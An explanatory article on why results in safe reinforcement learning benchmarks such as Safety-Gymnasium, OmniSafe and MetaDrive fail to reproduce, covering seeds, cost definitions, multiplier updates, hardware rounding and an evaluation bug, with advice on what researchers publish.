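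Published results for longer runs on this task agree more closely on return than on cost. After 10 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 55% of PPO's in OmniSafe and 54% in SafePO, but its cost was 12.1 in OmniSafe and 5.5 in SafePO. Both costs are within budget, so a table that reported only pass or fail would not show this difference.

### Repeating the same experiment

An experiment may give a different result even when it is repeated with exactly the same configuration. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026) tested whether PPO-Lagrangian could be made safer with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The method gives the agent a small bonus when the scene resembles descriptions of safe driving. On MetaDrive's hard setting, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget, called the catastrophe rate, fell from 31.6%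 to 19.4%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

The researchers then trained a second set of agents with the same effective configuration. The two sets' catastrophe rates differed by 7.5 points on the easy setting, 6.8 on the medium one and 8.2 on the hard one. On the four seeds that both sets used in the hard setting, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement. The researchers conclude that they can detect the direction of the improvement but can't estimate its size precisely.

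A difference of 11.5 points is roughly what entirely new seeds would produce. The catastrophe rate on the hard setting had a standard deviation of 8.9 points between runs, so the difference between two four-run averages has a standard error of 6.3 points. Reusing the seed numbers therefore seems to have reproduced very little of the original runs. Random traffic is a likely reason, since MetaDrive can draw new traffic at each reset independently of the scenario seed, and the researchers kept this randomness during training.

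The tests used fixed traffic and a new simulator for every episode, because a reused simulator can carry information from one episode into the next. Repeating five episodes this way reproduced their returns, costs and lengths exactly, but these controls did not make training repeatable.

The study could not match episodes by seed on Bullet-Safety-Gym, because the same seed does not recreate the same starting state there. Two algorithms tested with the same seeds therefore face different episodes, so analysing them as matched pairs is a mistake. The study instead treated the episodes as independent and ran 200 per policy. The catastrophe rate was 12.7% with CLIP and 13.2% without it, too close to show an effect.

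An earlier round of tests led to different conclusions about MetaDrive. It used random traffic, a shared simulator, 20 episodes per policy instead of 50, and a pool of 100 scenarios instead of 10,000.

| MetaDrive setting | Earlier test: without CLIP | Earlier test: with CLIP | Final test: without CLIP | Final test: with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
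| Hard | 28.3% | 26.7% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The apparent benefit moved from the medium setting to the hard one. The trained policies also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the test procedure. It does show that repeating only one version of this study could have confirmed or contradicted its main claim, depending on which version was repeated.

The choice of baseline had a similar effect on FormulaOne. The CLIP method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. The PPO-Lagrangian configuration closest to CLIP's had a rate of 2.5% (one episode out of 40), and the other had a rate of 18.3%. The researchers regard the comparison as uninformative about safety, but a paper that reported only the weaker baseline would have shown an improvement of about ten percentage points.

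### Why results diverge

A benchmark task can change while keeping its name. When Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium, they adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce excessive shaking. PointGoal1 results from before and after the rebuild therefore come from slightly different robots and different versions of the simulation software.

Cost definitions can be ambiguous even within one suite. Safety Gym has an option to add up the costs of simultaneous violations instead of recording a total cost of 1, so two users of the same task can measure different quantities. Ji and colleagues also describe the cost in the velocity tasks misleadingly. They give it as the robot's speed, but by that definition an agent that ran above the Ant's limit of 2.62 for 1,000 steps would have a cost of at least 2,620. Unconstrained PPO's cost on this task in OmniSafe is 958, which fits a cost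 of 1 for each step above the limit. Someone who rebuilt the task from the text would get a much stricter benchmark.

The rule for ending an episode can determine whether an algorithm looks safe. OmniSafe includes a variant of PPO that ends episodes early for safety reasons. On five of the eight navigation tasks, its cost is exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, presumably because the episode stops once the agent reaches its cost limit. Other algorithms in the same table run for the full episode. The same rule could be used on a physical robot only if the robot had a safe way to stop.

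The same setting can also have different effects depending on how a library implements it. In the basic Lagrangian update, a step size of 0.035 and an excess cost of 150 raise λ by 5.3. OmniSafe updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent ones. In two MetaDrive runs with initial excess costs of 45 and 150, λ first rose by 0.035 in both. At an excess of 150, the first updates under the two methods therefore differ more than a hundredfold, and readers can't tell which method was used if a paper reports only "a multiplier learning rate of 0.035".

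Other defaults differ just as much. Ray and colleagues used networks with two layers of 256 units and collected 30,000 steps per update for the Point and Car robots. The FormulaOne agents used two layers of 64 units and collected 20,000 steps per update. Over 10 million steps, the multiplier can therefore change about 333 times in the first setup and 500 times in the second.

Finally, the hardware can change a calculation slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order on each run. Even a tiny discrepancy can change an action, which changes the data for the next update, and after millions of steps two runs may produce very different policies. OmniSafe's developers obtained their published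 results on ordinary processors and recommend using them to match those results as closely as possible. The MetaDrive study used a shared cluster with several models of graphics processor, so hardware may also have contributed to the gap between its two sets of runs.

### What shared libraries can't fix

A shared library removes some of these differences by giving researchers the same algorithm implementations, default settings and log format, so they don't have to rewrite CPO for each new paper. Ji and colleagues compared their code line by line with established open-source versions.

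Even careful checking doesn't settle which version represents an algorithm. On all four navigation tasks that Ji and colleagues used for comparison, the original FOCOPS code had both higher return and higher cost than SafePO's version. On the Car robot's Button task, the original code's cost was six times the budget, while SafePO's was 1.2 times. A researcher could therefore call FOCOPS unsafe or nearly safe on that task, depending on the implementation used.

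Widespread use of one library can also make an error look like a solid finding. The MetaDrive study used scenarios 0 to 9,999 for training and was meant to use scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 for testing. But the evaluation code divided each test scenario's number by the size of the training pool and used the remainder, so it loaded scenarios 0 to 49, which were in the training pool. Anyone who repeated the test with the same code would get the same results and draw the same wrong conclusion about performance on new roads. The researchers found the problem and describe their results as applying only to the training distribution.

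A second implementation written from the task's definition has a better chance of exposing such an error. If the two implementations give different results, researchers can swap one part at a time, such as the simulator, the policy update or the evaluation code, until they find the cause.

### What researchers need to publish

OmniSafe provides scripts, default settings, training logs and raw data, which is more than most papers offer. But its example script lists only the six velocity tasks, so repeating the navigation results requires editing it. Publishing the exact command for every reported number would remove the guesswork. Each command should come with the versions of the suite, simulator and library, the hardware model, and a saved copy of every setting, including defaults.

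The same archive should include the code that computes the cost and ends an episode, because a written description can be wrong. It should also record what each seed controls, including when a seed sets the agent's initial network but not the traffic. Where a suite ignores seeds, researchers can save the starting states instead. They should also log which scenarios the agent saw in training. The MetaDrive researchers did not, so they can't measure how many of their test roads the agents had already seen.

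Results should include the return, cost and length of every test episode, labelled by training run. Readers can then apply a different budget, calculate a violation rate or check what a standard deviation refers to. Any claim about training-time violations needs the full cost curve from training. Failed and excluded runs should also be listed. In the FormulaOne results, the researchers state that they excluded one run because it had saved only its untrained starting policy.

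Saved policies let other groups repeat the test without repeating the training. If the original policy gives the same constraint cost on another group's computer but a newly trained one does not, the difference comes from training. Without the original policy, the other group can't tell whether the training or the test has changed.

Researchers can also train one configuration twice and report the gap between the two sets of runs. For a study with two methods and ten seeds each, repeating one method with five seeds adds a quarter to the number of training runs. On MetaDrive's hard setting, the researchers did this and found a gap of 8.2 points between two sets of runs of their own method.
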